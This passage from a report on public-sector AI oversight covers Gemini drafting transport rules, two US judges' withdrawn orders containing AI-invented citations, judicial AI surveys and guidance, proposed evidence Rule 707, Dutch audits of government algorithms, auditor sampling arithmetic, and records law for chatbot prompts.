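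The staff shortage also makes it harder to check the AI tool, because building a test from old applications takes experienced reviewers away from new drugs. An understaffed agency will tend to put off this work, even though it then depends more heavily on a tool it has not measured. The shortage is a poor reason to skip the test altogether, since a few hundred files would be enough to start with.

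The people responsible for Elsa have changed too. Makary resigned in 2026, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, and the acting chief information officer also left, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in July in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy specialist, said it was unclear who was leading and governing the agency-wide work. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. But on 1 December the agency was getting another acting commissioner, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. An auditor asking why the FDA accepted Gemini for safety reviews might find that everyone who made the decision has left.

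### Transportation rules drafted with Gemini

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, cars, freight trains and gas pipelines, planned to draft new rules with Gemini. At a demonstration for staff in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that getting from an idea to White House review should take 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones, and wanted "good enough."

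One such draft, for the Federal Aviation Administration, already existed but had not been published. One of the staff recalled that in the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text that people would have to obey.

There is a reasonable case for the practice. Rules often take years, and people can die while a safety rule is delayed. Much of a rule's preamble, the long explanation before the legal text, is background that staff adapt from earlier documents. The department had also lost thousands of employees, including more than 100 lawyers. A proposed rule gets more outside scrutiny than almost anything else a government writes. The department has to publish it with its reasons, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Anyone the rule harms can then go to court. Airlines can therefore read whatever Gemini wrote in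 a proposed rule, which drug companies cannot do with the output Elsa gives reviewers.

The legal risks come mostly from the preamble. Courts apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test to rules too, and an agency also fails it if its explanation runs counter to the evidence. The Supreme Court set out this test in 1983, when it ruled against the Transportation Department for scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. A preamble that cites an invented study or overlooks an objection would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. The FDA already uses AI to organise public comments on its proposed rules. If a similar tool files a pipeline engineer's warning under "general opposition", the agency may never answer it, and the engineer would notice and could raise the omission in court.

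A subtler problem is that the reasons may not be the agency's own. Courts expect agencies to give "genuine justifications for important decisions", a phrase from a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that Judge Lin quoted against the Pentagon. If officials decide on a rule first and then ask Gemini for 40 pages of reasons, the pages may be fluent, and even correct, without explaining why the officials chose the rule. This was possible before AI, as the Pentagon's memorandum shows, but a lawyer had to spend time writing the reasons and might have spoken up if they could find no good one. A sensible minimum would be for officials to write down their reasons, the evidence and the alternatives they rejected before anyone opens Gemini, and for a named person to check every source in the draft afterwards.

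Zerzan told the January meeting that the department was "flooding the zone". If working faster lets the department publish five times as many proposals, the companies, unions and safety groups that comment on them will have five times as much to read. Many will use AI to read the proposals and write their replies, and the department will then need AI to sort the replies.

The Department of Transportation's highway safety agency regulates Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Alphabet is the parent company of both Waymo and Google, which makes Gemini.

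The main federal conflict-of-interest safeguards fit this situation badly. Criminal law bars officials from working on matters in which they or their close family have a financial interest, but it applies to people, not AI models. Procurement rules restrict contractors whose other business could bias their advice to the government. Those rules were written mainly for consultants and engineers, and it is unclear how they apply to a general-purpose tool that a civil servant prompts for a first draft.

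A bias towards Waymo could matter even if nobody intended it. A model trained on a great deal of Waymo's published safety research might default to the company's way of measuring safety, and a rule built on that measure could suit Waymo better than its competitors. The department could test for this by asking Gemini and another company's model to draft the same rule on driverless cars, then having its engineers examine where the requirements differ. Competitors and pedestrians could both object during the comment period, but pedestrians are less likely to have staff who read proposed rules.

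## Judges who use AI

Anyone harmed by a federal rule or a refused benefit can usually ask a court to review it, but the judge or the judge's staff may use AI too. In July 2025 two US district judges withdrew orders full of mistakes. Neither publicly confirmed that AI had caused the mistakes until October, after a senator asked.

### The two withdrawn orders

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, ruled on 30 June 2025 that shareholders could go ahead with a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited. It also attributed quotations to court decisions that don't contain them and described other judges as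 refusing to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

The lawyer did not ask Neals to change the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, and in August he issued a new one that reached the same result. The errors had already started to spread. Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025) noted that lawyers in a separate case had complained earlier in July that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies". They probably complained because someone had cited the opinion against their client.

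On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity programmes in public education while the court considered the case. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not part of the case, cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in it, and misquoted the law it was blocking. The defendants pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the day after that.

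They also asked Wingate to explain the errors and to put the original back on the docket, the court's public list of filings. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and writing that "no further explanation is warranted". A month later, in another of Wingate's cases, a magistrate judge required a lawyer to explain under oath how invented citations had got into a brief. Grassley asked Wingate how the two situations differed.

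### What the judges told the Senate

Both judges replied in October through the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which his chambers and the law school prohibited. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the docket. So the clerk was using the tool to summarise filings that would have shown who the parties were.

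Both also said the errors got out because someone had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual rounds of review. Bruce Green, who directs a law and ethics centre at Fordham University, was sceptical. In remarks collected by the AI Incident Database, he asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two drafts released by accident both contained AI errors.

If the drafts were released by accident, their glaring errors need not be a coincidence, because nobody would notice an accidentally released draft without such errors. But unreviewed drafts would then be reaching the docket more often than anyone knew, which is hardly better. The other possibility is that someone reviewed the drafts and missed the errors. Both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025).

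Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review of drafts. A written ban is clearer than a verbal one, but the intern had already broken two prohibitions. David Kemp, who teaches AI tools at Rutgers Law School, said in Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that it would be better to teach interns when to use AI and when not to. Such training would at least give them less reason to hide their use of AI.

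Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff must print the cases it cites and attach them. The printouts would have exposed most of the errors in Neals's opinion but few of those in Wingate's own order, where the mistakes concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of a statute. To catch those mistakes, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the docket.

Both chambers also check citations with a commercial tool, and both judges mentioned in footnotes that the tool itself contains AI. Their clerks are supposed to verify its work. This is the red-queen problem on a small scale, though a clerk can find out in a minute whether a case exists by looking it up.

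### How many judges use AI

The best figures for federal judges come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The 62% figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply.

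| Use | Judges themselves | Others in chambers, as reported by judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| No use of AI | 50.9% | 45% |

Very few judges reported using AI for the decision itself. Of the 110 who answered the question, two said they used it to make decisions, five to inform decisions, and two to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. But legal research can also shape a decision, as the CorMedix opinion shows.

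The survey probably understates use. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had just reported using one of the listed tools, some of them weekly. They may not think of the AI in a legal database as AI. Judges know even less about their staff's use, and several wrote that they were unsure what their clerks did. Before July 2025, Neals might well have answered that nobody in his chambers used AI to research opinions. One judge described a clerk who wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake, and the judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used.

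The most common tool was the AI research service in the legal database Westlaw, which 38% of judges had used, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. An AI tool connected to a legal database can look up real cases, so it is less likely to invent them. But lawyers on both sides of a case use the same databases. If the AI search misses a precedent for both sides and the judge's clerk, nobody in the courtroom may know it exists.

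A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, about 38% prohibited or discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy. More than 60% had not been offered training or weren't sure whether they had.

### Guidance on checking and disclosure

The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two judges withdrew their orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces. It recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

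State courts have taken different approaches. The California Courts (2025) model policy applies to court staff who use generative AI for any purpose, but to judges only when they use it for tasks other than deciding cases.

England and Wales also leave disclosure to the judge. The judiciary's October 2025 guidance says judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name, but generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Judges there have Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the product the VA inspectors used, on their work systems. The guidance suggests using AI for summaries, presentations and administrative work, and advises against using it for legal analysis or research that the judge cannot verify. It also tells judges to make sure summaries are accurate and to talk to their staff about how they use AI.

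Some judges voluntarily disclose their use of AI. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, stated in a decision that he had used AI to summarise the parties' papers. He said the case suited this use because the dispute was about disclosing documents, he was deciding it without a hearing, and he did not have to judge whether any witness was honest.

Colombia's Constitutional Court made it a duty to disclose AI use, in a case where the original judge had already disclosed a great deal. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, ruled that an autistic child should not have to pay charges for therapy. He had asked ChatGPT four questions and printed them in the ruling with the answers. One question was whether autistic children are exempt from the charges. Another was whether courts should grant claims of this kind, which comes close to asking for the verdict.

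In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court held that Padilla had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. A written ruling is weak evidence of the order in which a judge worked, so this finding depends a good deal on trusting Padilla's account. The court also ruled that judges may use AI for support, but that it must not replace them in assessing facts and evidence, reasoning or deciding. They must be open about using it and verify what it produces. The court ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council issued in December 2024.

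The Colombian approach is better for the losing party, who can read the question and see that it was a bad one. Its weakness is that disclosure invites an appeal, so a judge who has been careless with AI has a reason to keep quiet. It also depends on the judge knowing. Neither a duty to disclose nor a friendly talk with staff would necessarily have brought an intern's forbidden use of ChatGPT to light. (The EU has taken another route and classes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk.)

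### The proposed rule on AI evidence

US rulemakers have spent more effort on AI output that parties bring to court. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert used AI, the judge can examine that too. But a party might offer the output without an expert, for example through a police employee who ran a facial-recognition search and does not know how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies then, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

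Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap by applying the same tests to the output itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the committee's chair, says most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar replied that such evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases.

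The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note would have judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, which a person contesting an AI-aided decision also needs to know.

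But the committee did not send the new version out for comment. It wanted technical experts to examine the draft in the autumn and help decide whether a rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that the judiciary's work on AI rules was stuck on the burden for litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it.

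The draft's definition is a problem because it covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a chatbot's summary of a file is not obviously any of these.

Even a finished rule would not have helped the warehouse worker, because Social Security hearings don't follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a court reviewing a refusal works from the administrative record rather than holding a trial. The rule also would not apply to a judge's own research. A judge could put a question to an AI tool in chambers without the notice and proof of reliability that a prosecutor would have to give to offer the same tool's answer as evidence.

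### Whether published reasons and appeals are enough

A person who loses in court can appeal, but can seldom find out how the judge or the clerks drafted the judgment, because drafts and internal memos are confidential. The NEH's grant-holders got ChatGPT's answers by demanding documents and questioning officials under oath, but a litigant has no comparable way to question a judge. An appeal court reviews the judgment and the record, which won't include a clerk's chat with Perplexity.

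Defenders of the present system can reply that it hardly matters whether a judge used AI, since an invented quotation is just as wrong if a clerk made it up. The judge has to give reasons in public, the losing side's lawyers will search them for mistakes, and a higher court can correct any that the judge won't.

The two orders support much of this. Lawyers found the errors within 22 days in New Jersey and two days in Mississippi by comparing the orders with the filings and the cited cases, which required no knowledge of AI. Few of the agency decisions described so far got such prompt scrutiny.

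The judges corrected their own orders without any appeal, and the losing sides could not easily have appealed. In US federal courts, a defendant usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal a refusal to dismiss it, and a party usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order at all. If Neals had ignored the letter, his opinion might have stood for years.

The people who caught the errors were also unusually well placed to do so. CorMedix had a large law firm, and the Mississippi defendants included the state's attorney general. Both had lost, so they had a reason to look for errors. Many people in federal court have no lawyer, and both judges said they removed the faulty orders partly so that such people would not rely on them.

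In all the reported errors, an order contained something it should not have. Omissions are harder to prove. Suppose the warehouse worker's case reaches a federal judge, whose clerk summarises the record with AI, and the summary again omits the surgeon's letter. The opinion says that substantial evidence supports the refusal and doesn't mention the letter. The worker knows the letter exists, so she can object. But judges don't have to discuss every document, and she can't tell whether the judge read the letter on page 96 and found it unpersuasive or never saw it.

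It is also unclear how far AI shaped the outcomes. Neals reached the same result the second time, and Wingate wrote that his errors did not affect the "core legal reasoning". Both may be right, but experiments on human checkers suggest that people tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen. Repeating the result therefore does not show that the judge would have reached it without the AI's research.

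The original orders would be useful evidence on this, but both judges took them off the public docket. The clerks' offices kept copies, and the public can still read both orders because the defendants' lawyers had attached them to their own filings. Neals said in a footnote to his new opinion that he had withdrawn a "preliminary draft", but he didn't mention AI there. Grassley's letter overlooked the footnote. Grassley had asked exactly how staff used each tool and, if known, which version. The judges named ChatGPT and Perplexity but not the versions, and neither said whether anyone had saved the prompts or the tools' answers.

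## The Dutch audits of government algorithms

A litigant cannot make a judge hand over a clerk's chat with an AI tool, but a national audit office can ask an agency to explain its software before anyone has complained. In 2022 the Dutch national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined nine government algorithms. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows, and these ranged from simple decision trees to image recognition. None was a chatbot, and ChatGPT came out six months later, but an auditor could ask most of the same questions about a chatbot.

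### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority penalised tens of thousands of families on mere suspicion of fraud and pushed many of them into poverty, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). Many of the families had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities.

From April 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The model used nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, sometimes without evidence. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist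 raised a family's risk score, so an unproven suspicion could lead to another investigation. People could not find out why they were on a blacklist.

The model selected people for investigation, but officials made the accusations and demanded the money back. The model also wasn't involved in every case. Chermaine Leysner, the mother whose story opens the Politico article, received her repayment demand in 2012, before the model was in use.

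Amnesty International said the parents had "no effective remedies", DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. In August 2026 the cabinet said it regretted not telling parliament sooner that officials had recovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026).

The benefits office stopped using the model in July 2020. The audit office had picked the model for its 2022 audit but had to drop it because the audit covered only algorithms still in use.

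### Nine algorithms and 63 questions

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report of the audit, explains how the auditors chose the nine algorithms. They wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies, and they looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought were most likely to have problems. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate of government algorithms in general.

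The auditors used a framework that their office had published in 2021 after consulting many government organisations and drawing on existing laws and standards. It has 63 questions: eight on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT management. Ethics is a fifth theme, covered within the other four. The questions include whether the agency compares the algorithm's input with its output, so that nobody drops out of the process by accident, and whether it keeps logs of how the algorithm works.

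The agency had to explain what it had done about each risk and supply documents as proof. The auditors also held interviews and looked at the models. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a safeguard was ineffective, they counted the remaining risk as high unless the context or another measure reduced it. The agencies then saw the assessment and could respond. This led to at least one correction, because the draft report had wrongly said that the identity-data office had no public privacy policy.

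An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main points. Three passed and six failed.

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Fines-collection agency | Matched number plates to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Told municipalities which welfare payments to check | Passed | |
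| Enterprise agency | Scored applications for covid business support | Failed | IT management |
| Benefits office | Helped decide claims for rent benefit | Failed | IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helped decide state pension claims | Failed | IT management |
| Police | Predicted where and when crime was likely | Failed | No bias checks or privacy assessment, IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Control of the supplier, IT management |
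| Identity-data office | Checked the quality of passport photos | Failed | Control of the supplier, no privacy assessment, IT management |

All six algorithms that failed had the same IT problem. The organisations could not show that only the right staff had access to the data and the algorithm or could change it. If anyone might have altered the code, auditors can't be sure that the version they are examining is the one that made last year's decisions.

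Most of the organisations did not check for bias. The report gives an example of how bias can arise. Suppose officials once more vigorously pursued people who hid a live-in partner than those who committed other kinds of fraud. An algorithm trained on records from that time will be best at finding that kind of fraud. If most of the people caught were women, the algorithm will select more women for investigation, and the investigators will then find more offences by women.

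The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. Passing meant that the organisation had reasonable safeguards, not that its algorithm gave the right answers. The report doesn't describe auditors deciding finished cases again, but they did notice that the enterprise agency had made no similar check itself. It had never analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so nobody knew whether its decisions on those applications were right.

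The minister responsible for digital government asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use. The officers said they could for now, and the minister accepted that assurance. Some of the organisations disputed the findings, and the auditors called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The audit office can publish its findings and follow them up, but it can't order an agency to stop using an algorithm.

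### Access to the algorithms, and a supplier's black box

The Government Accounts Act gives the audit office the right to examine records across central government, so it could get this evidence without a lawsuit. Because it also audits every ministry's annual report, the agencies knew that the auditors would return. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) describes this yearly audit as covering each minister's spending, operations and policy results.

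The audit also needed staff who could understand models as well as contracts. The office has been investing in its own digital and data-driven research methods since 2021, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2022* (2023). The work was easier because seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, and the auditors could explain in outline how the models they saw worked. They could not have explained a large language model in the same way by inspecting it.

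Other countries' auditors can use the same questions. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the journal of the international association of audit offices, presented the framework to auditors abroad. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, which brings together European audit offices, lists it in a shared catalogue. The Dutch office and its counterparts in Finland, Germany, Norway and the UK have also written a guide to auditing machine learning. Sharing methods saves small offices from inventing their own, but all offices that use the same list will miss whatever it leaves out.

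The auditors learned least about the passport photo algorithm. The identity-data office had outsourced its development and maintenance under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photo the algorithm used, so the auditors couldn't find out either. They could not rule out that it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others. An auditor's right to see an agency's files is of little use if the agency never got the information from its supplier. The office was partly at fault, because it could have asked for the information before it signed the contract.

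In its reply, published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the identity-data office said it had already fixed the problem with its checks on its supplier, which could no longer change the algorithm without the office knowing. It added that it had received no complaints from the public, though someone whose photo a computer rejects will probably just have another one taken rather than complain.

Suppliers can evidently disclose some details of their algorithms. The government's public register of algorithms, the Algoritmeregister, has an entry for a photo-checking algorithm from an outside company, which includes the type of machine learning. According to the entry, the algorithm no longer learns from new photos and judges positioning partly from the contrast between pixels. An auditor who read about the use of contrast would want to test the algorithm on faces with different skin tones.

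### The 2024 survey and the algorithm register

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. All of them replied, and they listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of all the systems, and only 5%, or about 22, were in the public register. According to the Dutch text, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 120 systems were in use at the time.

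The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk, because European rules are stricter for high-risk systems. US rules are similarly stricter for high-impact AI.

The survey was broader than the 2022 audit but less detailed. The answers were self-reported, and the auditors interviewed only 11 of the organisations in depth, according to slides by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024). The survey also left out staff's ad hoc use of tools such as ChatGPT, according to NL Times (2024), so it would have missed a benefits officer pasting a claimant's file into a chatbot.

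In October 2026 central government's internal audit service, a separate body, published two studies of how officials use the register and the government's guidance on algorithms. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises both. The auditors read 37 register entries from ten organisations. Administrative details were nearly always correct, but the impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of all entries. The field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros.

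Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. The register is therefore likely to be least complete for commercial tools, as the US inventories are.

In the other study, six of eight organisations had barely heard of the guidance beforehand. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with privacy law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such an indicator, nobody can test whether an algorithm is failing at its purpose, because failure hasn't been defined.

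### What the watchdogs found in 2025 and 2026

The police have since dropped their crime-prediction system, according to NL Times. The benefits office has been slower to respond to criticism of a newer algorithm, which it has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The aim is to help them report changes in time, and more than 1,800 had accepted help by June 2024. In May 2025 the audit office reported serious flaws. Colleagues who investigate abuse could read advisers' notes on conversations with parents, so a parent's admission of a mistake might have been used against her. On 5 December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

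The audit office has also looked at dependence on suppliers. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Het Rijk in de cloud* (2025) counted 1,588 cloud services. The government did not know what type of cloud 26% of them used, and it had not made the required risk assessment for two-thirds of the most important ones. Commercial chatbots usually run in the cloud too, so an agency that doesn't know what its cloud services are will struggle to trace where a claimant's file went.

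None of the Dutch audits described so far tested a chatbot's answers. It is also unclear whether the audit office now uses AI in its own work, or under what rules. The office lists documents, interviews and observation as its methods for the 2022 audit, so the red-queen problem did not arise there. But at nine algorithms per audit, it would take 14 audits to cover the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, which is a strong reason to automate. The VA inspectors print a note saying that they used Copilot Chat. If the Dutch office uses AI, it could go further by answering its own 63 questions about the tool and publishing the answers.

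### How many files an auditor has to read

An auditor who wants to know whether decisions are right, and not just whether the safeguards exist, has to check some of them. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen files contain no error at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The auditor needs 149 files if 2% of decisions are wrong, and 299 if 1% are. As with the earlier sample of 400 files, the total number of decisions hardly affects how many she needs. This is useful for a system like the Dutch benefits office's, which calculates €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

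If the 149 files contain no errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, but not that it is zero. If they contain one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. The work is manageable, since one person spending three hours on each file would finish in about three months.

Random sampling is good at finding errors that are spread across all the files, but it can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and wrongly refuses 400 of the 1,000 applicants who have a particular kind of foreign birth certificate. The error rate is 40% in that group but only 0.4% overall. A random sample of 149 files would include one or two people from the group on average, and 55% of the time it would contain none of the wrong refusals. The auditor would need 748 files for a 95% chance of finding one, and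 a single wrong refusal in a sample that size would look like an ordinary slip.

If she suspected a problem with those birth certificates and drew files only from that group, six would be enough. But she has to know where to look. The auditor can read a simple algorithm's rules and see which groups it treats differently, as she could have seen nationality among the inputs to the childcare model. A chatbot has no such list of rules. Complaints and appeals can point to a group, but only if its members file them.

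Privacy rules can make it harder to compare outcomes between groups. The Dutch auditors want agencies to make these comparisons, but they also criticised the police for collecting nationality data they did not need. Both demands are reasonable, yet an agency that doesn't record nationality can't compare its decisions by nationality unless it gets the data elsewhere.

The auditor also needs a reliable source for the right answer. If she checks a decision against the same government register that the algorithm used, she will repeat any mistake in the register. The audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) warned in *Een schat aan gegevens* (2 December 2026) that these registers are not well enough protected against disruption and misuse. That warning was about security, but a tampered record would mislead both the algorithm and the auditor.

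The sample sizes are also only large enough if the reader recognises every error. If she notices only four out of five, she needs 186 files instead of 149. If she gives the reading to an AI model that catches two out of five, about the share the second model caught in the example with a correlation of 0.6, she needs 373. A larger sample won't reveal errors that the model always misses.

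## Rules on keeping prompts and logs

An auditor who finds a wrong decision in her sample will want to know whether AI caused it. To find out, she needs to see the official's prompts and the AI's responses. Public-records laws largely determine whether these still exist, and legislators wrote most of those laws with paper and email in mind.

### When a prompt is a US federal record

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions, and they may destroy records only on a schedule the National Archives has approved. The National Archives gave agencies their current instructions on AI on 21 August, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026).

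Under the guidance, whether chatbot material is a record depends on what staff do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it or saving it in an agency system. A prompt is likely to be a record if an agency system has captured it and staff have circulated it or used it for more than their own convenience. An answer is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it and used it for official business. The agency has not necessarily "received" text that is only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers. The National Archives treats commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini themselves as non-records, unless the agency has significantly modified them.

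In the warehouse worker's case, the agency could argue either way about whether the chatbot's summary was a record. The officer relied on it to refuse her claim, which suggests that it was, though he only read it in a chat window and never saved it. Even if it was a record, the guidance lets staff destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, once the later one exists. The summary arguably fits this category, because the officer used it to write the refusal letter. The agency could then delete it on the day it posted the letter, before the claimant knew she had anything to appeal. The guidance does not cover the separate duty to preserve evidence, which begins when an agency expects a lawsuit, and agencies don't expect one from every person they refuse.

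In one of the National Archives' examples, an agency may require staff who use AI to search for documents under freedom-of-information law to keep their prompts, in case they have to defend the search in court. In another, an agency's log of its employees' AI use becomes a record when the agency uses it to investigate one of them. Officials therefore have rules for keeping prompts when the agency may need them, but there is no matching example of a member of the public who needs the prompt behind a refusal.

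Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their exchanges with AI. The test makes this easy to do, even by accident. Saving prompts creates records that an agency must manage and may have to disclose, and it can avoid both duties by letting the prompts disappear.

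The Archives can reasonably reply that records law has never required officials to keep every rough note, and that an archive of every half-formed question would be tedious to search. The Act still requires adequate documentation of decisions, and the guidance repeats that agencies' records policies must protect the rights of the people affected. A careful agency could take that as a reason to save the summary. But each agency makes this judgement for itself, and a busy one will probably choose the interpretation that lets it keep fewer records.

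Some states and cities are stricter. In North Carolina, officials generally can't destroy prompts or AI-generated records except under a retention schedule, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Seattle requires any generative AI tool it approves to let the city export all prompts and outputs, as MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington state, noted in 2024. It is sensible to settle this before buying a tool, because a city needs to be able to export these records to archive them.

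The president's chats fall under a different law, the Presidential Records Act. This autumn, two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of President Trump's use of AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

### GAO's dispute over records

An agency can also keep a record but refuse to show it to the auditor. Congress's auditor spent the 18 months to September 2026 trying to find out what DOGE's teams could see and change in six agencies' computer systems. A request for prompts would rest on the same legal right to agency records, although that audit was not about AI.

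According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four of the agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and managed grants, contracts, staff and money. Those agencies did not give the auditors enough information to determine whether team members could view or alter personal data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer questions about access. Only three agencies supplied any information about their security controls, and it was incomplete. The Department of Education, for example, produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth.

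Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that the agencies gave different reasons. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the leader of its minority-party members. Three other agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of this affected its right of access, and that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information from these agencies.

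GAO is probably right about the law, but it still didn't get the documents. It can sue for records, though its best-known attempt, over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, failed in 2002 when a judge ruled that GAO lacked standing. Auditors inside a department may get more access. The VA's inspector general was reading internal messages about chatbots and interviewing leaders while the VA was not answering GAO.

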